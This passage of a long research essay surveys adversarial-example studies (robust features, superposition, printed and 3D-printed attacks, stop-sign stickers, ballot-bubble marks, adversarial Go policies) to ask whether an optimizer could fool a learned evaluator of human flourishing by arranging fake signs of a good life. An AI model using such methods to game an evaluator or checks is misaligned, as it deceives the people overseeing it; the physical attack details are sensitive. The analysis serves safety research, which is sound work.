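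Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this matters by training a simple linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so visible features account for some of the 63.3%. His figure is a lower limit, because a more complex classifier might extract more. With the shifted labels, it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% result is therefore the sounder of the two, as Goh also concluded.

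Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no reusable pattern. He searched for changes that made one network choose the wrong class while ten other networks, trained on the same task, still chose the right one. The changes fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but fooled a newly trained one only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for changes made by the standard method. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the shifted labels. A network trained on his images classified 2.8% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 70.8% of the photographs the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible animals.

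Nakkiran also built a task in which no faint pattern predicts the label. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a deep network until it had memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. The network then changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. It had been robust early in training, before it began to fit the wrong labels.

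Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing faults in networks will not be enough as long as some do. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since the changes that taught a new network nothing also failed to fool one. The two sides agree about the experiments, and both kinds of adversarial example evidently exist. A second evaluator of flourishing trained on the same lives would probably share the first one's errors if they came from a regularity in the data, but probably not if they came from an accident of training.

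Nakkiran's criticism of the definition is harder to answer. He observes that for any robust feature, one can define a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all ordinary data. For example, a feature could equal average brightness but reverse whenever a certain faint speckle appears. If the speckle never occurs naturally, this feature is as useful as brightness, but its fragile part carries no information about the world. Engstrom and colleagues concede a similar point that Goh makes in another comment, that their definition admits features that combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. They answer that such features could not have produced the 43.7%, because the attack would have flipped only the useless part and the new network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong class. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

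### Patterns that only some methods learn

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stricter test of whether a feature is real, requiring it to be useful to several different learning methods. Helping a classifier is not enough, because a meaningless mark planted in every picture of a cat would do that too. Li and colleagues rebuilt images from robust and standard classifiers, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained networks on these images with labels and with three methods that use no labels: filling in hidden parts of an image, removing noise, and matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning). Finally, they checked how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned.

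Each kind of feature's score is its worst result across learning methods, as a share of the accuracy the same method achieves on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. On a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust features kept 64.5% of normal accuracy when the network learned from labels but 7.4% under contrastive learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with the same method, but poorly between methods.

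These results are consistent with the claim that the patterns predict labels in ordinary photographs. A method trained without labels is unlikely to learn a pattern that barely affects how an image looks, even if the pattern predicts the label well. Training on labels rewards learning such patterns, and any evaluator of flourishing has to learn from labels at some stage.

Li and colleagues give stronger evidence against the other half of the original argument, that robust features are enough to make a network robust. They built a robust version of CIFAR-10, trained networks on it, and attacked them with a stronger method that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Accuracy fell to 3.52% for a network trained with labels and to 0.23% for one trained by contrastive learning. Better data did not make the networks robust, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from how networks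 represent what they learn.

### Many features in few neurons

Superposition may be this further source. Neural networks seem to represent a concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across neurons. A layer of 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but it can represent 100 concepts if their directions overlap. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, where few concepts are active at once.

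An attacker can activate many overlapping directions together. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated directions. Raising one of these by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to "dog", but raising all 200 by 0.1 adds 1. The same arithmetic applied to the linear evaluator with 10,000 inputs, but here the inputs are concepts inside the network instead of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are easier to fool because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the training data, the networks packed more of them together and attacks became more effective, apart from one dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial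 training made the networks pack fewer features. In a real image classifier, they could only estimate superposition indirectly, by training a second network to break the activity down into separate features. This worked better on robust classifiers, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the classifier's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. They could not change superposition directly in a real classifier, so they could not measure how much of its weakness superposition causes.

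In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made the connection more exact. They trained simple networks on a task whose true answer they could recompute after any change. The networks had more classes than internal dimensions, so the directions representing the classes had to overlap. They calculated the best attack from these overlaps alone, and a standard search found attacks that pointed almost the same way (similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical). When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks transferred between networks at a rate of 5% when the inputs varied independently, and 98% when correlations among the inputs forced every network into the same arrangement of directions.

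They found some evidence of the same mechanism in image classifiers. An attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship", as the overlaps between classes predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when they forced the ten CIFAR-10 classes through two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, so the high correlation comes from an artificial case. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

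On this account, whether a pattern is fragile depends on both the pattern and how a network stores it. Ships and horses are real, and representing them is useful to a network, but a faint mixture of the two is not evidence of a car. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this could also explain the relabelling result, because an attack activates combinations of individually useful features. Stevinson and colleagues expect such combinations to lie off the manifold, since natural images do not contain them. An actor might still be able to assemble one physically, for instance by furnishing a room with many small objects that have no bearing on how its occupant lives. None of these experiments tested whether real objects could produce the required mixture.

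### Changes that people see too

So far, people have served as the fixed standard, because they still see a deer after the network has changed its answer. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that small changes to a photograph can also change what people see. They used classifiers to design the changes, then showed the altered photographs to people recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The classifiers had the same architecture and differed only in how much adversarial training they had received.

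The changes had a total length of up to 30, ten times the limit of 3 used in the adversarial training of the most effective classifier. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, a change of length 30 would alter each number by about 8% of the brightness range. Random changes of this size do not affect people's answers, and changes designed with a standard classifier had almost no effect. When the changes were designed with a robust classifier, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When those changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real image from the target category, at the same size of change, had no such effect.

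Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the results, and the method also worked on arbitrary pictures from the internet, where 55% of answers matched the target. But people typically needed changes about twice as large as the classifiers did for the same disruption.

It is debatable whether these people were fooled. If a photograph of a dog looks enough like a cat, "cat" may be a fair description of the image. How well somebody is living, though, does not depend on how the recording looks. If people's judgements of lives can shift in a similar way, training an evaluator to agree with people could leave it with the same errors they make, and a person checking the highest-scoring states would then miss those errors. But people judging a life usually have longer than a fifth of a second, and they can ask questions.

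### Signs of a good life that somebody can produce

The definition of a robust feature refers to a set of permitted changes, and nothing requires those changes to be small or to involve pixels. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with a comment by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer that small pixel changes are a tiny part of what a model should withstand. For an actor in the world, the condition becomes

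*E*[ min over *s′* in *A*(*s*) of *y* · *f*(*o*(*s′*)) ] ≥ *γ*

where *y* is +1 if the people in state *s* live well and −1 if they do not, and *o*(*s′*) is an accurate observation of the new state. The set *A*(*s*) contains *s* and the states that the actor can bring about from it without altering whether those people live well. A sign of flourishing is physically non-robust if it is useful in ordinary data but fails this condition. The answer depends on the actor, since a landlord can have a flat cleaned but cannot fill a city's parks.

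Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the people in a set of recordings live well, and that 80% of them smile, compared with 30% of the others. Count a smile as +1 and its absence as −1, leaving out the rescaling. The average of *y* · *f* is then 0.6 among those who live well and 0.4 among the rest, or 0.5 overall, so smiling is a useful sign. If an employer orders everybody to smile, the average falls to 0 and smiling carries no information. If the employer orders only the badly off to smile, the average falls to −0.2 and smiling becomes evidence of a bad life. The minimum in the definition is lower still, because it also lets the actor stop contented people from smiling, but an optimizer that raises scores would gain nothing by doing that.

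Busy parks and tidy homes can also have causes other than flourishing. Parks fill up where people have free time, feel safe and know others to meet, but a city could also fill them by paying people to sit there or by letting their homes get too cold to stay in. A tidy home often reflects energy and spare time, but it may also reflect fear of an inspection or a cleaning firm's visit an hour before the camera arrived. A home where nobody lives also stays tidy without any effort.

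As with the two measures of distance, there is a mismatch between the money, time and effort an actor needs to produce a sign and the weight an evaluator gives it, because an evaluator trained for accuracy weighs each sign by how well it predicts the labels. Cleaning a flat takes a morning and changes most of the pixels in a photograph of it, while ending the occupant's chronic pain could take years and might hardly change the photograph. If both signs predicted the labels equally well, training for accuracy would not favor the one that is much harder to fake. Keeping up false signs throughout a life may be far harder than any of these examples.

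The analogy with pixel patterns is weak in places. People who label images don't notice those patterns, but everybody knows that smiles can be forced. Ordinary recordings include shop assistants and wedding guests, so an evaluator can learn from its training examples that a smile at a cash register is weak evidence of flourishing. Counterexamples to the pixel patterns exist only if somebody constructs them. An actor trying to fool the evaluator would therefore do better to use signs that were rarely faked in the training examples.

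Pixel attacks also combine thousands of tiny changes, while a smile or a tidy room is a single large one. Smiles are more like the shortcut that Engstrom and colleagues describe in another reply, in which a classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse in a field as a frog. A green background is a real, visible property of many frog photographs, and anyone with a green cloth can reproduce it. This makes it more plausible that physical states could fool an evaluator, but the relabelling experiments support that idea only indirectly because they concern invisible patterns.

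A physical change, unlike a small pixel change, may also change the correct label. If a city pays people to sit in a park, they might make friends there, and a clean home can lift its occupant's mood. Producing a sign of living well raises *W* somewhat, along with the score, if the sign is partly a cause of living well. If the sign is only an effect, as a smile mostly is, producing it leaves *W* unchanged or lowers it. Correlations in the training data do not distinguish causes from effects, so the evaluator may give both the same weight.

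The relabelling experiment suggests a way to measure how much an evaluator could rely on such signs. Researchers would record people who live badly, change only what an outsider could easily arrange, such as their expressions, rooms and company, and label the new recordings "living well". They would do the reverse for people who live well, then train a new evaluator on these recordings alone. If it judged ordinary lives correctly much more often than chance, the signs an outsider can arrange would be enough on their own to make an evaluator seem competent.

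## Can real objects fool a classifier?

Researchers have tested physical deception mostly on things much simpler than human lives, such as printed pages, plastic animals and road signs. These tests nearly meet the definition of a fooling state, because the object exists, the camera records it accurately, and the right answer stays the same, as when a turtle has an odd pattern on its shell. Since 2016, researchers have built many objects that fool classifiers in the laboratory, but these objects have worked much less well against commercial products. Classifiers also fail on ordinary objects in unusual positions, and an optimizer could exploit those failures without designing any pattern.

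### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether altered images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They used an office printer and a phone camera, pointed roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light. Software then found the corners of the page and cropped out each picture. The researchers did not adjust the images for the camera, so they regarded their results as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

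"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared three attacks, each limited to changing a pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The fast attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used on handwritten digits, takes a single step. The iterative attack takes many smaller steps and recalculates the best direction at each one. The least-likely-class attack also takes small steps, but towards the class that the classifier rates least likely, so it might make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane.

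| Attack | Accuracy on altered digital images | Accuracy on photographs of the printed images | Share of successful attacks that photographing undid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The classifier still recognized between 71% and 80% of the unaltered pictures after they were printed and photographed. The attack that was most effective on screen was the least effective on paper. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps rely on subtler patterns, which the printer and camera are more likely to destroy. Tests with simulated distortions support this. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and iterative attacks, while blur, noise or image compression could undo 80% to 90% of the attacks that took many steps.

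A repeat of the experiment used only images that, on screen, had made the classifier at least 80% confident in a wrong answer. The fast attack did better on these images, but photographing them now undid 87.5% of the least-likely-class attacks. High confidence in a wrong answer apparently indicated that the pattern depended on exact pixel values.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the set-up, but guided the search with the classifier's outputs on photographed printouts instead of digital files. The resulting images reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero in many cases when printed, but worked poorly as digital files. The experiment used only six pictures, but it suggests that much of the loss in 2016 came from using digital files to search for images that had to work in print.

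### The objection from distance and angle

Fooling a phone held straight above a page is easier than fooling a car, which sees a road sign from a changing distance and angle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the physical adversarial examples of the time did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They believed that each pattern works only at the scale it was designed for, so a car would misread a stop sign only from a small range of distances. They asked whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they expected adversarial examples to become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

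*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism behind this sensitivity. As a camera moves away, neighbouring parts of a pattern fall on the same pixel, which records their average colour. A fine checkerboard of slightly lighter and slightly darker squares becomes plain grey, while a broad dark patch stays dark.

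An answer to Lu and colleagues came in the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, a method that searches for one pattern that works across many views. Let *x* be the original surface pattern of an object and *x′* the altered one. Let *t* be one way of viewing it, with a particular angle, distance and light, and let *T* be the range of views that the attacker wants to cover. The method looks for the *x′* that maximizes

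*E*[ log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) ]

where *E* is the average over views *t* drawn from *T*, *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class *y*, *d* measures how different the two objects look, and *λ* sets the penalty for a visible difference. An ordinary attack optimizes a single fixed view.

Suppose that with one pattern on a turtle, the classifier gives "rifle" a probability of 99% from the front, but only 1% from the left, the right and behind. With another pattern, it gives 80% from all four sides. The average logarithm of the probability is about −3.5 for the first pattern and −0.2 for the second, so the method chooses the second. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, one very bad view lowers the average by more than several excellent views can raise it.

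The linear evaluator described earlier helps explain why such patterns exist and why they have to be more visible. For a fixed pose and light, each pixel is a weighted mixture of spots on the object's surface, plus a constant. If the evaluator is also linear, darkening one spot changes the score by a fixed amount that depends on the pose. If darkening a spot adds 1 from the left and subtracts 1 from the right, the effects cancel on average, so the attacker is better off with a spot that adds just 0.2 from every side. Covering more views rules out more of the strong but inconsistent effects, so the attacker has to make larger changes to the remaining spots. Athalye and colleagues found the same tendency with a deep network, where a wider range of conditions generally required a larger change.

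"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first tested its method on 1,000 flat images, which were randomly rotated, resized, shifted, brightened and overlaid with noise. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's class in 96.4% of the views. In simulations of ten three-dimensional objects, each with 20 randomly chosen target classes, the average was 83.4%, although the method did much worse for some combinations of object and target class.

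They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, with "rifle" and "espresso" as the respective target labels, and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognized a turtle in 2. It called the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong answer in 31 and was right in 10. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. The classifier had recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time.

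These results are stronger evidence against the objection about angle than against the one about distance. Athalye and colleagues designed the printed objects allowing for any rotation and for light between half and double the normal strength, but they varied the camera's distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The method is also not guaranteed to work outside the range of conditions the attacker chose. If conditions vary enough, no pattern can work, for example when every pixel changes to a random value.

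In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit sign. The attack succeeded in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Lu's group replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Using data shared by Eykholt's group, they reported that the standard detectors of the time still found the stop sign. Unlike a classifier, which only has to name a sign, a detector has to find signs in a whole scene.

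In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage for a whole vehicle in a driving simulator, with cameras 5 to 40 metres away, in every direction around the vehicle and in four kinds of light. They counted a success when a detector's confidence that a vehicle was present fell below 50%. In the simulator, the camouflage succeeded 82% of the time against detectors built from convolutional networks and 80% against those built from transformers, a newer design. On a 1:18 scale model of a car, the figures were 73% and 71%. When the design process no longer favoured smooth colours, the 82% fell to 68%, which fits the explanation that distance averages fine patterns away. The results answer the objection about distance in simulation, but the test on a model car doesn't establish that the camouflage would work on a real car in traffic.

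An attacker can also put a sticker on the camera lens instead of altering the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes dotted stickers that the camera's user would hardly notice. This counts as falsification under the definition used here, because the image no longer shows the scene accurately, and a clean lens would remove the problem.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Most tests of altered traffic signs used models that academic researchers had trained themselves. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS 2025) reports the first large-scale test on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but these successes did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic work had suggested.

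Wang and colleagues say one likely major reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognizing it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign therefore has to fool the system throughout the car's approach. Academic tests had usually measured the share of frames in which the attack worked.

Suppose a car takes ten pictures as it approaches a stop sign and registers the sign if it recognizes it in any of them. If the pictures were independent, an attack that works in 84.8% of pictures would hide the sign for the whole approach with a probability of 0.848^10, or about 19%. The real figure would be higher, because stickers that work in one picture will probably work in the next. The same rule makes it easier to get the car to register a fake sign. A fake that is recognized in only 10% of pictures has a 65% chance of being recognized at least once in ten, again assuming independence.

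An evaluator of flourishing that combines many observations would have similar strengths and weaknesses. If one sign of misery is enough to lower a person's score for the month, an optimizer has to hide every sign of misery all month. If the evaluator scores the month by its best moment, one cheerful afternoon could be enough for a high score. The protection therefore depends on how the evaluator combines the observations, not just on how many there are.

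### What a screen test fails to predict

Two measurements from 2026 show that digital results are still an unreliable guide to physical ones. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 altered pictures of the bubbles voters fill in on paper ballots. The imagined attacker controls a ballot printer and adds faint marks to blank bubbles so that a classifier counts votes nobody cast. The researchers trained four classifiers and attacked each in six ways at six strengths, with 1,000 pictures for every combination.

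One attack limits the largest change to any pixel, another limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and a third limits the sum of all the changes, which favours a few stronger marks over faint noise everywhere. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on screen and then on paper, at attack strengths that a panel of six election-security experts had judged imperceptible.

| Classifier | Limit on the largest pixel change | Limit on total length | Limit on the sum of changes |
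|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% | 50.0% → 60.3% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 94.6% | 50.0% → 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 (convolutional) | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 98.9% | 0.0% → 97.1% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.8% → 50.3% | 49.9% → 50.1% |

Half of the bubbles were blank and half were filled, and classifiers often misread all the blank ones but read the filled ones correctly, for an accuracy of 50%. For VGG-16, the two attacks that were perfect on screen almost completely failed on paper, and the one that was weaker on screen caused the most errors. Printing also changed which classifiers were easiest to fool. ResNet-20 was the easiest on screen but made almost no mistakes on paper, while CaiT was almost as easy to fool on paper as on screen.

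Printing may not explain all of these recoveries. Kamal and colleagues ran the scans through a noise-removing network before classifying them, and this network may have removed some of the attack. They also measured how closely the printed noise resembled the digital noise in three ways, but none of the measures reliably predicted which attacks would work on paper. An attacker therefore cannot simply choose the pattern that prints most accurately.

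In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that look like scratches or small markings. A program adds short coloured strokes to a photograph until they cover about 2% of it, then replaces individual strokes with more effective ones. It needs only the classifier's scores, not knowledge of its internal workings. Against a standard classifier, it succeeded on 98.4% of digital images, after an average of 796 trials. Circles and ellipses worked nearly as well as rectangles, so the attack does not depend on a particular shape.

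In a separate preliminary test, the success rate fell from 99% to 46% when the altered images were photographed with a phone. A rival method fell from 85% to 52% under similar conditions, so the attack that worked better on screen was again less successful in front of a camera. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the phone was always 20 centimetres away and never tilted, but the program had not accounted for the camera when choosing the strokes.

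Attacks designed to account for the camera seem to lose less of their effectiveness when moved from simulation to physical objects. The vehicle camouflage's success rate fell by about ten percentage points between the simulator and the model car. The turtle's success rate was 82%, close to the 83% average for simulated objects, but the baseball's was only 59%. These experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, and published results may overstate how well attacks work. Bagley and colleagues note that most physical tests of patches are limited and qualitative because each patch takes so much work to make and test. They propose screens and life-sized cardboard figures to make the tests repeatable.

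In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that their patch reduced the average precision of three detectors to 28% on digital images, compared with 54% for a plain grey patch. They also claim high success rates in the physical world, but give example photographs instead of a rate.

All of these losses come from searching in simulation and then acting in the real world. An optimizer that rearranges real things and measures the score gets its feedback through the real cameras, so a pattern that the lens destroys never scores well. But this search is slower than one on a computer, where Gupta and colleagues needed 0.22 seconds for each image. The 796 trials would take five and a half days if each required ten minutes of moving real objects, and 66 years if each meant changing somebody's circumstances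 and waiting a month to see the result. An optimizer could shorten the search by running many trials at once on different people, or by searching in simulation first, though simulation would bring back some of the loss.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

Classifiers can fail even on objects without specially designed surfaces like the turtle's shell or the stickers on the stop sign. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) took detailed computer models of familiar things, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and turned and moved them in front of a virtual camera. The classifier recognized these objects in their usual poses but was wrong in 97% of the poses the researchers sampled. For example, it could classify a school bus lying on its side as a snowplough.

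More than 99% of the poses that fooled this classifier also fooled two others trained on the same photographs, and 75.5% fooled a detector trained on different ones. The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because classifiers that each fail on nearly every pose will mostly fail on the same ones anyway. All four models probably fail for the same reason, since few training photographs show, for example, a bus from underneath. Some of the sampled poses would confuse a person too.

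These failures are far easier to find than the patterns in pixel attacks, because a random rotation was usually enough to fool the classifier. A system trying different actions could find one by accident, even with no information about how the classifier works.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for bad viewpoints deliberately. They built a three-dimensional model of a real object from ordinary photographs, then looked for camera positions from which a classifier would misjudge it. A single bad position would be of little practical use, because nobody can place a camera with perfect precision. They therefore searched for a whole spread of positions, *p*, that maximizes

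*E*[ *L*(*v*) ] + *λ* · *H*(*p*)

where *v* is a viewpoint drawn from *p*, *L*(*v*) is the classifier's error from that viewpoint, and *H*(*p*) is the entropy of *p*, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out. The weight *λ* sets how much the spread matters. Expectation over transformation looks for an object that fools the classifier from many views, while this method keeps the object as it is and looks for the views. They tested 40 classifiers on images from the viewpoints they found, and accuracy dropped substantially. An optimizer that faces fixed cameras could get the same images by turning the object.

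Photographs give similar results to rendered images, which may have flaws that confuse a classifier. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects at home in assigned positions and rooms and from assigned angles, such as a chair on its back or a hammer on a bed. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the 50,000 images than on standard test photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unaltered photographs for *Natural Adversarial Examples*, keeping only those that one standard classifier got wrong. Another classifier, not used in the selection, got about 2% of them right. The photographs were the worst cases from a much larger pool, so this result doesn't show how common such photographs are, but an optimizer also looks for the worst cases.

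Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, have reduced these failures considerably. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, and compared it with an ordinary classifier that had the same accuracy, 76.2%, on standard photographs. On the household objects, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ordinary classifier 32.6%. On the natural adversarial photographs, the scores were 77.1% and 2.7%. Part of the second gap arises because those photographs were selected for fooling a classifier much like the ordinary one, and the photographs CLIP does worst on would be different.

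More capable models later gave mixed results on unusual poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested several image classifiers and three large vision-language models. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were unreliable on objects in strange orientations, while Gemini 1.5 did very well. People also did very well when they had time to look, but their performance fell to about the classifiers' level when they saw each image only briefly. Newer models have since replaced all three vision-language models, and Gemini's result suggests that this weakness is not permanent.

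Baiqi Li, Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues (2024) found a wider range of errors with *NaturalBench*, a set of 10,000 questions about ordinary photographs. They paired each question with two images that require different answers, so a model cannot succeed by guessing what is usually true. People scored above 90%, and the leading models of the time scored 50 to 70 percentage points lower. The questions required judging relations and details in a scene, which an evaluator of human flourishing would also have to do.

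A fooling state must cause an error in a particular direction, so a failure to recognize something is not enough. The classifier could have given the toppled bus any of a thousand wrong labels. Causing a specific wrong label is harder. Even in digital tests, Gupta and colleagues produced a chosen label for only 43% of images, compared with 98.4% on the same classifier when any wrong label counted. An evaluator that gives a single score can err only by scoring too high or too low, so an unusual scene that confuses it is much more likely to produce the error an optimizer selects for. The optimizer can discard every scene that scores too low and keep the few that score too high.

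In terms of the three nested sets, a bus on its side and a hammer on a bed are physically possible but rare among the observations classifiers learn from. The equivalent for an evaluator of flourishing would be real people and objects in an arrangement nobody had recorded. For example, birthday parties probably accompany good lives in ordinary recordings. If a household had to hold one every day, the guests, cake and candles would be real, but the training examples would contain nothing like that household.

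## Does the weakness survive when an optimizer can act only through legal moves?

The turtle and the stop-sign stickers could have almost any pattern, and nobody was working against the attacker. In a game, an attacker can reach only the positions that the rules allow, and must do so while an opponent tries to win. Researchers have still found poor players that reliably beat very strong game-playing systems by steering the game into positions those systems misjudge. The clearest case is in Go, where the losing programs are far better than any human.

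Early attacks on game-playing networks were not limited to legal moves. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), the attacker alters the images that Atari-playing networks receive. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues objected in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that an attacker can rarely do this in practice. A pedestrian can walk into view of a self-driving car's camera, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. They therefore limited their attacker to actions available to another player in the same game.

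### Opponents that fall over

Gleave and colleagues used games in a physics simulator. In one, a humanoid robot has to run past another robot and cross a finish line. The runner had trained by self-play, against earlier versions of its opponent, for hundreds of millions of time steps. The researchers then froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The blocker could observe what the runner did but had no access to the runner's network.

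The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over too, although nothing had touched it. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner was reacting to what it saw by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of its games, but won 99% against the contorted one. The contorted blocker had been winning because the runner reacted badly to accurate observations of its body.

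Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victims, and training had found particular positions that were. The victims in a penalty shoot-out were less reliable, and random or limp opponents beat them in 30% to 50% of games.

The rules of a game can also make this kind of attack harder. In sumo, a robot loses as soon as it falls, so the attacker could not lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack worked even less well in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the number of values in the victim's input that the attacker controls, which is 24 for humanoids and 15 for four-legged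 robots. This fits the arithmetic of many small changes, but four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Retraining the runner against the contorted blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. A new round of attack then produced one that won at least as often as the first had, by lying where the runner would trip over it. Tripping the runner is closer to ordinary blocking, so the retraining may have removed some of the original confusion. The robots were also not very skilled by human standards, and a more capable system might never have had this weakness.

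### A superhuman judge of Go positions

Go provides a test of that possibility. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, learned Go by playing against itself. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and its policy network suggests moves.

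KataGo's value network is a learned evaluator of board positions. In the notation used earlier, *s* is the board, *V* is the network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning, and *W* is how good KataGo's position really is. The network receives the whole board, so missing evidence cannot explain a wrong estimate.

KataGo also looks ahead. Before each move it explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time to a tree. Wherever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

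*V̄*(*c*) + *α* · *π*(*c*) · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*))

Here *V̄*(*c*) is the average estimate for the positions explored after *c*, and *π*(*c*) is the probability the policy network gives *c*. *N* is the number of positions in the tree from that point on, *n*(*c*) is the number after *c*, and *α* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has explored little.

Suppose *α* is 1 and only one move would save a threatened group, but the policy network gives that move a probability of 0.001. After the search has examined about 1,600 positions, the move's bonus is 0.001 × 40 = 0.04. The search will pass over it if the estimates for other moves are more than 0.04 higher. The same value network produces the estimates further down the tree, so the search may not correct a mistake until it reaches the capture.

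Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to exploit such mistakes. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from the attacker's own moves, and used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they matched it against a later version or one that searched more.

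The first successful attacker exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It left scattered stones in areas that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed without removing them. Under the computer rules used, KataGo then got no points for those areas. Playing without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of the games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but the true figure was 1.2%.

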